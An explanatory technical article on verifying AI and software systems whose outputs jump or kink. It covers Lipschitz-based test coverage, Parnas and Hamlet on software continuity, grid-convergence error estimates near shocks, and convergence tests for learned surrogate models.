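# Verifying AI systems whose outputs are not smooth functions of their inputs

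## What smoothness gives a tester, and what is lost without it

Verifying a computer system means checking that it does what its specification requires. In most cases nobody can test every input, so a tester runs the system on some inputs and draws conclusions about the rest. Those conclusions are easiest to defend when the system is smooth, in the loose sense that a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output. A spring that stretches 10 millimetres under one weight and 12 under a slightly heavier one will stretch about 11 under a weight halfway between. Many AI systems are not guaranteed to behave this way. A credit model made of decision trees can switch from approval to refusal when an applicant's income changes by one dollar. An image classifier outputs one label or another, with nothing in between, and a language model reads and writes discrete pieces of text. Ordinary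 programs can change just as abruptly wherever they branch on a condition.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers and people who write scientific simulations use the terms "verification" and "validation" differently. To a software engineer, verification is checking that a system meets its specification, and validation is checking that the system is right for its real-world purpose. Suppose the specification of a braking controller requires full braking whenever an obstacle is closer than 30 metres. Checking whether the controller does this is verification, and checking whether 30 metres is enough on a wet road is validation.

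In scientific computing, the specification is a set of equations, such as those for heat flow through a wall. Verification checks that the code solves the equations correctly, often by rerunning it on finer and finer grids. Validation checks, usually against measurements, that the equations describe a real wall well enough. According to the NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms*, a reference for people who simulate fluid flow, the two words mean the same thing in most dictionaries and even in common usage among technical staff. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a standard for the terms, *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022), and has scheduled a new edition for 2027. The tests below are verification in the software engineer's sense.

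### Continuity, jumps, kinks and Lipschitz bounds

A function is continuous at an input if its output can be kept as close as desired to its value at that input by keeping nearby inputs close enough to it. The area of a square is a continuous function of its side length. A jump is a point where the output changes abruptly, as postage does at the weight where one price band ends and the next begins. A kink is a point where the output is continuous but its slope changes abruptly. The absolute value of x has a kink at zero, where the slope goes from −1 to 1.

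A Lipschitz bound is a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. In symbols, |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for every pair of inputs x and y. The function 3x has the bound 3. A function with a kink can still have a bound, as the absolute value does with L = 1. A function with a jump has no bound, because its output changes by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short distance. Some continuous functions have no bound either. The square root rises from 0 to 0.001 as its input goes from 0 to 0.000001, a ratio of 1,000, and the ratio grows without limit closer to zero.

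### What one passed test covers

Suppose the specification requires the output to stay at or below some limit, and a test gives an output that is below the limit by m. Moving the input by a distance r can raise the output by at most L × r, so the output cannot pass the limit as long as L × r is no larger than m. The one test therefore covers every input within m/L of the tested one.

If a system has a single input between 0 and 1, with L = 10 and m = 0.5, each test covers 0.05 on either side, so ten tests at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 cover the whole range. With two inputs, and distance measured as the largest change in any one coordinate, each test covers a square of side 0.1, and 100 such squares tile the unit square. In d dimensions, the number of tests is L/(2m), rounded up to a whole number, raised to the power d. With the same L and m, ten inputs need 10 billion tests. No other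 placement could use fewer, since each test covers one ten-billionth of the volume.

At a thousand tests a second, 10 billion tests take about 116 days. If the margin is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the tester needs 20 tests per dimension, and testing takes more than 300 years.

Even this calculation depends on two conditions. First, every test has to pass with a margin of at least m. Where the output is closer to the limit, each test covers a smaller region, so the tester has to add more tests. Second, the bound L has to come from knowledge of the system, such as its equations or code, because tests reveal only the steepest slope between any two tested inputs, and the true L may be any number above that.

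Without a bound on how much the output can change between nearby inputs, a passed test covers only the input tested. A tester can sometimes check every possible input, because computers store numbers with finite precision. The standard 32-bit format has about 1.07 billion values from 0 up to 1, and a tester could check them all in twelve days at a thousand a second. But two such inputs have about 10^18 combinations, which would take some 36 million years at the same rate.

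People who test ordinary software face the same growth in the number of cases. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) consider a device with 20 inputs of 10 possible values each, which gives 10^20 combinations, when most budgets allow for a few hundred test cases. For a continuous input, they count 10 equivalence classes, which are ranges within which a tester treats all values as interchangeable. A Lipschitz bound and a margin would justify this treatment; without them, it is a guess about the program. They reduce the number of tests by making a different kind of assumption. If each fault can be triggered by some combination of n or fewer inputs, then testing all combinations of n inputs is about as good as testing everything, provided that the inputs take few discrete values and the behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events.

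A step function is the simplest example of what goes wrong. Suppose the output is 0 for every input below 0.37 and 1 from 0.37 up. The ten tests at 0.05, 0.15 and so on return four zeros and then six ones. A tester who draws a straight line between the results at 0.35 and 0.45 will predict an output of 0.2 at 0.37, where the true output is 1. The same two results suggest a Lipschitz bound of 10, since the output rises by 1 over a distance of 0.1. Tests at 0.36 and 0.37 would suggest 100, tests at 0.369 and 0.370 would suggest 1,000, and the estimate grows without limit as the tests on either side of the step get closer together. The ten results do at least reveal a change somewhere between 0.35 and 0.45. If the output returned to 0 at 0.38, all ten tests would give 0, and the tester would have no evidence that the output changes at all.

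### Five sources of non-smooth behaviour

How much a tester can recover depends on where the lack of smoothness comes from. Kinks are the mildest case. Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. A network of weighted sums and ReLUs is continuous and has a finite Lipschitz bound, so the count of tests above still applies, although the bound may be too large to be very useful. Methods that rely on the slope changing gradually can be unreliable at the kinks.

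Jumps inside the computation are worse. A decision tree compares an input with a threshold and returns one constant on one side and a different constant on the other. An if-statement can also create a jump, but it doesn't always. Code that returns x when x is positive and −x otherwise computes the absolute value, and its two branches agree at zero, where they meet. The tester therefore has to check whether branches agree where they meet, not just count them.

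Discrete outputs produce jumps even when every step before the last is smooth. A classifier typically computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. When the top two scores are 0.501 and 0.499, a tiny change in the input can reverse their order and change the label. The tester can examine the scores instead of the label. If each score has the Lipschitz bound L and the highest score exceeds the next by g, the label cannot change within a distance of g/(2L), because over a distance r the highest score can fall by at most L × r and any other score can rise by at most L × r.

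When inputs are discrete, as text is, every function of them is trivially continuous, so continuity is useless to a tester. Text cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts, and no text lies halfway between "approve the loan" and "do not approve the loan". If distance is measured by counting changed words, a small Lipschitz bound would be a defect, because adding the two words "do not" reverses the instruction and a correct system should respond very differently.

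Unlike the other four cases, run-to-run variation means that a system's output is not a function of its input. A language model, for example, often gives different outputs for the same input, so passing a test once may not show that it will pass the same test again.

### Continuous on paper

Proving continuity is not enough for a tester. For example, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − 0.37))) is a continuous S-shaped curve that climbs from near 0 to near 1 around x = 0.37, and k sets how steeply it climbs. Its slope is ky(1 − y), where y is the output. The slope is largest at y = 1/2, so the Lipschitz bound is k/4.

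For k = 4 the bound is 1 and the curve is gentle. For k = 1,000,000 the bound is 250,000. The function is still continuous and has derivatives of every order, but it climbs from 0.01 to 0.99 over a distance of about nine millionths. With a margin of 0.5, each test covers two millionths on either side, so a single input needs 250,000 tests. At 0.36 and 0.38 this curve differs from the step by so little that 64-bit arithmetic rounds the difference away, and a tester comparing the two functions there would see identical results.

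Conversely, some functions with jumps are easy to test. Suppose a system's output has the bound L = 10 before it is rounded to the nearest 0.01. The rounded output has many jumps, but rounding moves each value by at most 0.005, so the outputs for two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most 10 × r + 0.01. A test with a margin of 0.5 then covers a radius of 0.049, compared with 0.05 without rounding. The tester needs a limit on how far the output can move between tests, and continuity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful limit.

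### Parnas, Hamlet and continuity in software

The classic statement that software lacks this regularity is *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US Strategic Defense Initiative on battle-management computing and submitted these eight short essays explaining why he thought the software would not be trustworthy. The first essay divides engineering products into analog, discrete and hybrid systems. Continuous functions describe analog systems, so Parnas writes that these systems hold "no hidden surprises", because small changes in inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in outputs. An engineer can then combine mathematical analysis with tests that the components stay within their normal operating range.

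Older discrete systems were reliable because they had few states and engineers could test every one. Computer hardware has a great many states, but manufacturers build most of it from copies of small circuits that they can test exhaustively one at a time. Parnas argued that software has far more states than the non-repetitive parts of hardware, lacks hardware's repetition, and is described by functions that are not continuous. He called this a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove. He saw logic as the natural replacement for continuous mathematics because it can handle discontinuous functions, but he judged the resulting expressions too complex for the programmers and computers of 1985.

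The argument is broadly sound but claims slightly too much for continuity. A "correspondingly small" change in output requires a moderate Lipschitz bound, which the steep sigmoid lacks even though it is continuous. Parnas's treatment of hybrid systems has held up better. For a circuit with a few diodes, he recommends identifying the finite number of operating states and applying continuous mathematics within each. The same method works for the step function. A tester who knows from the code that the output is constant on either side of a single threshold at 0.37 needs only two tests. Whether the method is practical for a given system depends on how many such pieces the system has and whether anyone can list them.

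In a later essay of the same set, Parnas also pointed out that even a program that provably satisfies its specification may not do what people expected, because the specification itself may be wrong or incomplete. Smoothness cannot remove this gap between verification and validation.

Six years later, *Defining software by continuous, smooth functions* (Demillo and Lipton, 1991) directly challenged the idea that classical analysis has no place in software. It proved that for every software system that can be described as a discrete state transition function, there is a smooth function on the real numbers that agrees with it on all legal states and has the same complexity. Demillo and Lipton suggested that the methods of analysis could therefore, in principle, be used in software engineering. The theorem is less helpful to a tester than it seems, because it puts no useful limit on how steep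 the smooth function can be. If 0.36 and 0.37 are neighbouring legal states with outputs 0 and 1, any smooth curve through both points has a slope of at least 100 somewhere between them.

In *Comments on "Defining software by continuous smooth functions"*, Foo (1993) accepted the mathematics and tried to reconcile it with a referee's objection that the discontinuity of software lies in the large changes of behaviour that small changes to the code can cause. This is a separate problem from jumps in the output as the input varies. A program's output may vary smoothly with its input, yet a one-character edit to the code may change its behaviour greatly, so the new version may fail a test that the old one passed.

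Dick Hamlet, a software testing researcher, connected continuity to whether a tester can trust what lies between two tests, notably in *Continuity in Software Systems* (2002). Parnas did not write about this himself. An engineer who has tested a physical product at two nearby points can interpolate between them, but a software tester in general cannot. Hamlet proposed several definitions of continuity for programs and tied all of them to the specification, since it makes sense to ask for a continuous program only where the required behaviour is itself continuous. Many applications are meant to be discontinuous. For example, a program that smoothed out a tax threshold would be wrong. On this view, part of Parnas's complaint is about the jobs people give to software, and it is a mistake to blame a program for jumps that its specification requires.

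Programs that have no Lipschitz bound may still have a weaker sort of continuity, in which failures tend to lie next to other failures. Bishop's *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* presents experimental and theoretical evidence for contiguous failure regions in the input space, which he calls "blob" defects. If a defect fills a blob, tests spaced more closely than the width of the blob will find it. Nobody knows the width beforehand, so a tester can use this regularity to decide where to look but not to certify the space between passed tests. Blobs can also mislead anyone who judges a system by its record in service. In a real-time system, successive inputs tend to resemble each other, and Bishop shows that when they drift in a random walk, the probability of failure falls as the time since the last failure grows. A long run without failures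 may mean only that the inputs have moved away from a large defect and not yet returned.

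## Error estimation by refinement, and what a jump does to it

A tester who relies on a Lipschitz bound has to know the bound before testing starts. People who simulate heat or airflow rarely know how steep their solution will be, so they estimate the error from the computed answers, using a refinement study. For example, a program that computes heat flow through a wall divides the wall into cells of width h and solves an approximate version of the equations on that grid. The user runs it on a coarse grid, then on finer ones, and estimates the remaining error from how much the answer changes. This requires no access to the source code and works very well for smooth solutions. When the solution has a jump, the same arithmetic can produce an error estimate that looks precise but is wrong.

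### Code verification and solution verification

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) divides verification in scientific computing into two parts. Code verification looks for programming mistakes by running the code on problems with known answers. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular answer, usually for a problem whose exact solution is unknown.

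Code verification depends on the order of accuracy, which is the power p in an error that shrinks like h^p, where h is the cell size. Halving the cell size in a second-order method divides the error by four. Theory gives the order for most simulation methods, though rarely for trained models, so a programmer can check whether a simulation code achieves it. That check requires an exact solution to compare with, and realistic equations seldom have one. The method of manufactured solutions therefore chooses a solution first, then adds a source term to the equations so that the chosen solution satisfies them exactly.

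For example, steady heat flow along a rod satisfies −u″ = s, where u is the temperature, s is the heat source and both ends are held at zero. The programmer picks a solution, say u = sin(πx), and differentiates it twice to find the source that would produce it, s = π² sin(πx). Given this source, the code should return sin(πx). With the standard second-order formula on 10, 20 and 40 cells, the errors at the middle of the rod are 0.00827, 0.00206 and 0.00051, falling by a factor of about four each time. If the errors had only halved, the programmer would look for a bug or try finer grids, since Jakeman and colleagues give both bugs and insufficient refinement as reasons for a low order of convergence.

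Comparing with a known solution matters because a faulty program can converge to the wrong answer. Suppose a wrong constant makes every temperature 1% too high. The answers at the middle of the rod are then 1.01835, 1.01208 and 1.01052. The changes between them still shrink by a factor of four, but the error never falls below 0.01. A refinement study alone would not reveal this error, so code verification has to come first.

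The test also covers only the code that runs on smooth problems, because the manufactured solution is smooth. Many flow codes switch to a cruder formula near a shock, and the test may never run that formula.

### Three grids and the observed order

Solution verification starts from an error model, E = C × h^p, in which C is the same on every grid. Suppose the user has three answers: f1 on the finest grid, with cells of width h, f2 with cells of width rh, and f3 with cells of width r²h. If each answer equals the exact value plus its error, then

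f2 − f1 = C h^p (r^p − 1)

f3 − f2 = C h^p r^p (r^p − 1).

Dividing the second line by the first removes both C and the exact value and leaves r^p. The observed order is therefore

p = ln((f3 − f2)/(f2 − f1)) / ln r.

Once p is known, the first line gives the error on the finest grid. Subtracting that error from f1 gives an estimate of the exact value, f1 + (f1 − f2)/(r^p − 1). This step is called Richardson extrapolation, and Lewis Fry Richardson introduced it in the early twentieth century. For a second-order method with r = 2, the correction is a third of the last change, f1 − f2.

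The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* works through an example from a supersonic engine inlet. The quantity of interest is pressure recovery, the fraction of the incoming air's total pressure that remains after it passes through the inlet. Three grids, each with half the spacing of the one before, give 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The changes are 0.00676 and 0.00196. Their ratio is 3.45, which gives an observed order of convergence of 1.79, compared with a theoretical order of 2. Extrapolating to zero spacing gives an estimate of 0.97130. The tutorial lists stretched grids, turbulence modelling and shocks among the likely causes of the lower observed order. It also recommends a refinement ratio of at least 1.1, because the effect of a smaller refinement is hard to distinguish from errors caused by rounding and unfinished iterations.

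Roy (2003), in *Grid Convergence Error Analysis for Mixed-Order Numerical Schemes*, advises using the extrapolated value only to estimate the error, not as the final answer. Extrapolation tends to magnify other numerical errors, and the result may violate conservation laws, such as conservation of mass, that the original solution obeys.

### The grid convergence index

Engineers often report just the percentage change between two grids, which can be misleading. Anyone can make that change small by choosing r close to 1. Patrick Roache proposed the grid convergence index, or GCI, as a uniform alternative:

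GCI = Fs × |(f2 − f1)/f1| / (r^p − 1).

Dividing by r^p − 1 corrects for the refinement ratio r and the order p. The safety factor Fs is 1.25 with three or more grids, and 3 with only two, where the user has to assume the order. For the inlet, the index on the finest grid is 0.103%.

The index is a cautious estimate of the true error, not a guaranteed bound, and Roy thinks a rigorous error band is probably unattainable for complicated nonlinear problems in several dimensions. Even the estimate depends on the grids being in the asymptotic range, meaning fine enough that the leading error term dominates and E/h^p stays constant. Phillips and Roy (2014) give this as the condition for Richardson extrapolation to be accurate.

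NPARC's tutorial checks the condition by testing whether the index for the coarser pair of grids is r^p times the index for the finer pair. For the inlet, the ratio of these two quantities is 1.002, and the tutorial concludes that the solutions are well within the asymptotic range. This check is much weaker than it looks, because if p is computed from the same three answers, the ratio reduces to f1/f2, which here is 0.97050/0.96854, or 1.002. It will be close to 1 whenever the two finest answers are close to each other. Using the theoretical order of 2 instead gives 0.86, which is more informative, and a fourth grid would be better still.

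### A smooth function, a kink and a step

The trapezoid rule is simple enough to show exactly what a jump does. To integrate a function, it divides the interval into cells, draws a straight line between the function's values at the ends of each cell, and adds up the areas under the lines. The table shows the results, with errors in brackets, for three functions on the interval from 0 to 1: x², the distance between x and 0.37 (which has a kink at 0.37), and a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.37.

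| Cells | x² | Distance from 0.37 | Step at 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.335000 (0.001667) | 0.2690 (0.0021) | 0.6500 (0.0200) |
| 20 | 0.333750 (0.000417) | 0.2675 (0.0006) | 0.6250 (−0.0050) |
| 40 | 0.333438 (0.000104) | 0.2670 (0.0001) | 0.6375 (0.0075) |
| Extrapolated, p = 2 | 0.333333 (0) | 0.26683 (−0.00007) | 0.6417 (0.0117) |
| Exact | 0.333333 | 0.2669 | 0.6300 |

For x², halving the cell size divides the error by four, so the observed order is 2, and extrapolation recovers the exact value of one third. For the step, the error changes sign twice, and the 40-cell grid is less accurate than the 20-cell grid. Extrapolating with p = 2 gives 0.6417, which is further from 0.63 than the finest grid's result. With p = 2 and a safety factor of 1.25, the GCI allows for an error of 0.0052, but the finest grid's actual error is 0.0075.

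The error model comes from a Taylor expansion, which describes a function near a point by its derivatives at that point. For a smooth function, the rule's error in one cell is h³/12 times the second derivative somewhere in the cell. Adding the errors from all 1/h cells gives h²/12 times an average second derivative. For x², the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the error is exactly h²/6 and C is the same on every grid.

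At a jump the function has no derivative, so the expansion does not exist. In the cell that contains the step, the rule returns half the cell's width, as if the step were at the midpoint. The error is the signed distance from the midpoint to the step. With 10 cells the midpoint is 0.35 and the error is 0.02, with 20 cells they are 0.375 and −0.005, and with 40 cells they are 0.3625 and 0.0075. Dividing these errors by h gives 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, so no single constant C fits all three grids.

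In this example the user at least gets a warning, because the changes between grids have a ratio of −2 and the formula for p requires the logarithm of a negative number. But the warning depends on where the step is. Moving it to 0.32 gives answers of 0.65, 0.675 and 0.6875, with a ratio of 2 and an observed order of 1. NPARC's check returns 1.02. Extrapolation then gives 0.70. The true value is 0.68, so the extrapolated answer is off by 0.02, while the finest grid was off by only 0.0075.

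Halving the cells always moves the midpoint by a quarter of the old cell width, in one direction or the other, so the ratio of successive changes is always 2 or −2 unless the step falls on a grid point. Extrapolating with p = 1 always places the step at one edge of the finest cell, although the user knows only that it lies somewhere inside.

A kink matters much less than a jump. The rule's error in the kinked cell is at most the change in slope times h²/8, so the error still shrinks roughly like h². However, its size depends on where in the cell the kink falls, and the observed order for the kinked function in the table is 1.58. Extrapolating with that order gives 0.26675, which is slightly less accurate than the finest-grid result. A user can therefore trust the general trend but not the extra digits from extrapolation.

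### Shocks and contact discontinuities

Most of the evidence about refinement with jumps comes from fluid dynamics. In a gas, a shock is a thin front across which pressure, density and velocity jump. A contact discontinuity is a boundary between, say, hot and cold gas moving together, where density jumps but pressure does not. Most codes capture jumps, meaning that the numerical method spreads each jump over several cells.

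*On sub-linear convergence for linearly degenerate waves in capturing schemes* (Banks, Aslam and Rider, 2008) reports that errors shrink at first order at shocks, but only at order p/(p + 1) at contact discontinuities, where p is the method's order on smooth problems. This order is 1/2 for a first-order method, 2/3 for a second-order one and 4/5 for a fourth-order one. It is always below 1, so if the flow contains a contact, the error there eventually dominates the total.

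The difference arises because the flow on both sides of a shock keeps compressing the spread-out layer, so it stays a few cells wide. At a contact, nothing compresses the layer, so it keeps widening. A method of order p behaves as if the equation contained an extra spreading term of size h^p, which gives the layer a width proportional to (h^p × t)^(1/(p+1)) after a time t. The average error is roughly the size of the jump times this width, so it shrinks like h^(p/(p+1)).

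To divide the error by ten, a second-order method needs cells about 3 times finer on a smooth problem, 10 times finer at a shock and 32 times finer at a contact. A user who overlooks the reduced order will also underestimate the error. If the average error shrinks like h^(2/3) and the user assumes p = 2 with r = 2, the GCI divides by 3 where it should divide by 0.59. The result is about five times too small before the safety factor, and even a factor of 3 does not make up for that.

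Measuring the reduced order is harder than predicting it. Banks and Aslam (2012), in *Richardson Extrapolation for Linearly Degenerate Discontinuities*, simulated a disc-shaped wave with a sharp edge on three grids, the coarsest with 400 points in each direction. The ratio of two differences between the solutions gives an estimate of the order, and there are three ways to choose the two differences. On smooth problems, all three choices give the same order. For the fourth-order method and the sharp-edged wave, they gave 0.64, −0.50 and 3.41, while theory predicts 0.80.

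The 0.64 came from comparing the change between the coarse and medium grids with the change between the medium and fine grids. Banks and Aslam proved, for a simpler one-dimensional wave, that this comparison gives p/(p + 1) if the refinement ratio is constant. The layers on successive grids differ only in width, so their unknown shape cancels from the ratio. With about 51,000 points in one dimension, they measured 0.67 for the second-order method, as predicted, and 0.83 to 0.86 for the fourth-order one. The two-dimensional result of 0.64 matches less closely, but they consider it reasonable. First-order methods gave nearly the same order in all three comparisons, but they call this fortuitous and warn users not to rely on it.

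The proof does not extend to the trapezoid example because it assumes a layer many cells wide, so that the jump's exact position within a cell hardly matters. A program that returns 0 for one input and 1 for the next has no such layer.

Shocks also complicate error estimation, as Roy found when he simulated a Mach 8 flow of nitrogen over a blunt cone on eight grids, from 8 × 6 cells to 1,024 × 512. His code was second-order and had passed a test on a smooth nozzle flow, but it switched to a first-order formula at the shock to prevent false oscillations. The observed order of the surface pressure, computed from the three finest grids, ranged from large negative values to 8 and was undefined at some points. Pressure errors averaged over the region near the body, excluding the shock, fell at second order on coarse grids but at first order on fine ones, because first-order errors made at the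 shock had travelled downstream into smooth flow. Avoiding the switch might not have helped, since Roy cites work by Carpenter and Casper in which third- and fourth-order methods without it also fell to first order on fine enough grids.

Roy's explanation is that the error has two terms, one proportional to h and one to h². Where they have opposite signs, they cancel at some cell width, and the answer moves first one way and then the other as the grid gets finer. He therefore fitted both terms. When each grid has half the spacing of the last, the estimate of the exact value becomes

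f1 + ((f3 − f2) − 5(f2 − f1))/3.

This worked well where the pressure changed direction. Where the pressure did not change direction, a plain first-order estimate was better, and no estimator was best everywhere. The formula assumes that the error is a sum of powers of h, which is still not true of a bare step. For the step at 0.37, the formula gives 0.667, which is further from the exact value of 0.63 than the result from any of the three grids.

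### Splitting the domain at the jump

If the user knows where the jump is, the cleanest fix is to treat the two sides separately. Integrating the step from 0 to 0.37 and from 0.37 to 1 gives exactly 0.63, provided each side uses its own value at 0.37. If the function curves smoothly on either side, each piece regains second-order convergence, and extrapolation becomes valid again.

The jump's location must be accurate, because an error of δ in the location adds an error of δ times the jump to the integral. For a program with one input, finding the location takes few runs. The 40-cell grid shows that the step lies between 0.35 and 0.375. Bisecting that interval ten times, each time keeping the half whose ends disagree, narrows it to a width of about 0.000024. A uniform grid would need about 41,000 cells to be that fine. But this bisection finds only one jump, and it finds none where two jumps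 cancel between neighbouring grid points. A user who wants to rely on the split needs other evidence, such as the code, that the list of jumps is complete.

With two or more inputs, jumps lie along curves or surfaces and are harder to locate. *Extrapolated DIscontinuity Tracking for complex 2D shock interactions* (2021) tracks the shock explicitly in two-dimensional flows, so the shock is not spread across grid cells. For a hypersonic flow past a blunt body, the tracked solution converged rapidly, at a second-order rate that could be measured properly. The shock-capturing solution had its largest errors along the shock, and according to the paper, such clean convergence curves are often hard to obtain with capturing methods.

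A less demanding option is to extrapolate only where the solution is smooth. *Convergence properties of finite-difference hydrodynamics schemes in the presence of shocks* treats extrapolation in powers of the cell width as valid in those regions, provided the grids are in the asymptotic range. Roy's cone suggests that the estimate must also include the first-order term of the errors made at the shock, unless those errors cannot reach the region.

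### Integrals, averages and several solvers

Refining the grid does not reduce the maximum error near a captured jump, because some grid point nearly always lies inside the layer where the jump is smeared. The average error still falls, because that layer takes up a smaller share of the domain. So people usually measure convergence for solutions with jumps by the average absolute error (the L1 norm) or by a single integrated quantity such as drag.

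NPARC's tutorial is too optimistic, as a general rule, about using Richardson extrapolation on quantities computed from the whole flow field. It states that extrapolation is invalid in the region of a discontinuity, but that "it is still felt" to apply to these quantities. Roy's drag values, which are integrals over the front of the body, also changed direction as the grid got finer. The trapezoid example is an integral too, and extrapolation made it worse. Integrating or averaging makes the answer converge when the jumps are bounded and the affected region shrinks, but extrapolation also needs a stable error pattern, such as the one Banks and Aslam established for linear waves.

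Another option is to compare different methods on one grid. *The Estimation of Approximation Error using the Inverse Problem and the Set of Numerical Solutions* (2021) notes that a generalized form of Richardson extrapolation is legitimate for flows with shocks, but that the order varies from point to point and the estimates oscillate, sometimes causing severe errors at single points. Instead, it infers the error from the disagreements among several solvers. This worked for interacting shock waves with at least three solutions from methods of different orders. The estimate has a remaining error proportional to the average error of the whole set, because a mistake that all the solvers share produces no disagreement. Adding solvers improved the results overall, though not steadily.

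### Strict bounds

When the order of convergence is unreliable, a user can bound the error instead of estimating it. The trapezoid rule places the step at the midpoint of its cell, at most half a cell from its true position, so the error is at most half the cell width times the size of the jump. With 40 cells the bound is 0.0125, so the integral must lie between 0.625 and 0.65, and it does. The bound holds wherever the step is and requires only one grid.

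The same argument covers any number of jumps. The total variation of a function is the total size of all its rises and falls. The trapezoid error is at most half a cell width times this total variation. For a function that only rises, such as a credit score that never falls as income grows, the total variation is the last value minus the first.

The user has to know the total variation, or an upper limit on it, from the code or the specification, because the grid values may not reveal it. For example, the 10-cell grid misses an output that is 1 between 0.37 and 0.38 and 0 elsewhere, as do ten evenly spaced tests. A user who calculated the variation from the grid values would get zero and claim an error of zero. The actual variation is 2, which gives an error bound of 0.1. The grid estimates the integral as 0 and its true value is 0.01, so the error is well within the bound.

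Strict error bounds are usually loose for smooth functions. For x² on 40 cells, the bound is 0.0125 and the actual error is 0.0001. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.0001 with this bound takes 5,000 cells, but a user who can use the second derivative to bound the error needs only 41.

Bounds for flow equations with shocks are harder to obtain and shrink more slowly. *Theory of shifts, shocks, and the intimate connections to L²-type a posteriori error analysis* (2023) reports that known computable estimators for first-order methods scale as h^(1/2) for a single equation. For systems of equations in one space dimension, it cites an estimator by Bressan, Chiri and Shen that scales as h^(1/3). Halving the estimate therefore takes cells 4 times finer for a single equation and 8 times finer for a system, even where cells twice as fine would halve the actual error at a shock.

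Refinement also becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. When a function of d inputs jumps across a surface, the cells that the surface crosses fill a volume roughly proportional to the cell width h, so the error bound still shrinks in proportion to h. But the number of cells grows with d just as the number of tests does under a Lipschitz bound, reaching about 10^17 for ten inputs and cells of width 0.02. Random sampling is then more practical, because its error does not depend on the number of inputs in this way.

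## Convergence tests for learned models

A refinement study works because the user can shrink the cells of a grid and see whether the answer settles on a value. Many engineers now replace slow simulations with surrogates, models that learn from past simulation runs to predict the result of a new one almost instantly. Dovelos (2026) notes in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* that a learned surrogate "has no grid to refine". Its developer can still increase the number of training examples, the number of adjustable parameters, or the effort spent on optimisation, the search for parameter values that fit the examples. A convergence test increases one or more of these and checks whether the error falls at the expected rate. This is verification in the scientific-computing sense, applied to training code instead of simulation code.

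### Approximation, sampling and optimisation error

Let f be the function to learn. Let g_best be the closest function to f that the model can represent with any parameter values, g_n the function that fits n training examples best, and g the function that the optimiser returns. Then

f − g = (f − g_best) + (g_best − g_n) + (g_n − g).

The total error has three terms: the approximation error, the sampling error and the optimisation error. It is at most the sum of their sizes, and reducing one term does little to lower the total once another dominates.

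Fitting a straight line to x² between 0 and 1 isolates the approximation error. The line with the smallest mean-square error is x − 1/6, and its root-mean-square error is 0.0745. A million training examples will bring the fitted line very close to x − 1/6, but the error will stay at 0.0745.

Adding an x² term to the model removes this plateau but not the sampling error. Suppose each training output contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A least-squares fit with k coefficients and n examples then has a typical error of 0.1 × √(k/n) at the training inputs. With 300 examples, this error is 0.01 for 3 coefficients and 0.032 for 30, even though the larger model can represent everything the smaller one can. So enlarging the model without adding data can make its predictions worse.

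The optimisation error depends on how long the search runs and where it ends. If each step removes 1% of the remaining error, 100 steps leave 37% and 500 steps leave 0.7%. A neural network may do worse, because its training can settle in a local minimum, a set of parameter values that no small change improves, and further steps then don't reduce the error.

A developer therefore has to refine all three together, and the convergence rate depends on how they do so. If a model with k parameters trained on n examples has an approximation error of 1/k and a sampling error of √(k/n), the two errors are equal when n = k³. Halving both then takes twice as many parameters and eight times as many examples. The error falls like n^(−1/3), so a developer who expected n^(−1/2) would suspect a bug even if the code were correct.

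*Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) lists five sources of uncertainty in learned models: noisy data, gaps in the data, extrapolation, an unsuitable model and the randomness of training. According to the paper, these usually overlap, so people can usually measure only their combined effect. The split above does not cover extrapolation if the developer measures all three errors on inputs like the training ones. More examples from the same range may not reduce the error on an input outside it.

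### Where convergence tests are feasible

Convergence tests are harder to run on learned models than on simulation codes. For most architectures, theory gives no convergence rate to compare the measured rate with. Training is also random, since it depends on the examples the developer happened to collect and the random starting values of the parameters. If the optimiser stops early or in a poor local minimum, the measured rate may reflect the optimiser rather than the model.

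Jakeman and colleagues consider the tests feasible now for three classes of method. Polynomial chaos expansions write the output as a sum of polynomials in uncertain inputs. Gaussian processes predict by combining the training outputs, with weights that depend on an assumed correlation between nearby inputs. Operator methods learn a map from one function to another, for example from the temperature along a rod now to the temperature along it an hour later. All three have some convergence theory. The first two also avoid most of the optimisation error, because ordinary linear algebra gives the fit once the developer has fixed the polynomials or the correlation.

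A Gaussian process also returns a variance with each prediction, which Wu and colleagues describe as a straightforward measure of its uncertainty. This variance can mislead when the target has jumps because, with the correlation fixed, it depends on the training inputs but not on their outputs. The variance between two neighbouring examples is the same whether their outputs are 0 and 1 or both 0.

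Richardson extrapolation is hard to apply to learned models, as Jakeman and colleagues warn. A learned model's error has several terms instead of one, plus random variation. Suppose a model's predictions should be 0.520, 0.510 and 0.505 as the training data is doubled twice, which extrapolate correctly to 0.500. If random variation between training runs shifts the last two by 0.003 each, to 0.513 and 0.502, the observed order becomes −0.65 and the extrapolated value becomes 0.532, an error of 0.032.

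Jakeman and colleagues advise developers to repeat training with new data samples and new random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. If the developer changes only the seed, the spread of results shows how much the optimisation varies. Changing the data as well adds the variation from sampling. Averaging the error over 16 independent runs reduces the random scatter by a factor of four, which may be enough to reveal a convergence rate that can't be seen in single runs.

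They also advise checking whether the training code can recover a known synthetic model, the counterpart of a manufactured solution. The developer chooses the parameters of a model of the same kind, uses it to generate training data, and trains a fresh model on those data. The approximation error is zero by construction, so any plateau must come from the data, the optimiser or a bug. For example, a code that fits cubic polynomials should recover all four coefficients, up to rounding, from four noise-free examples at different inputs. For a neural network, the developer should compare outputs rather than parameters, because swapping two units in the same layer changes the list of parameters but not the function.

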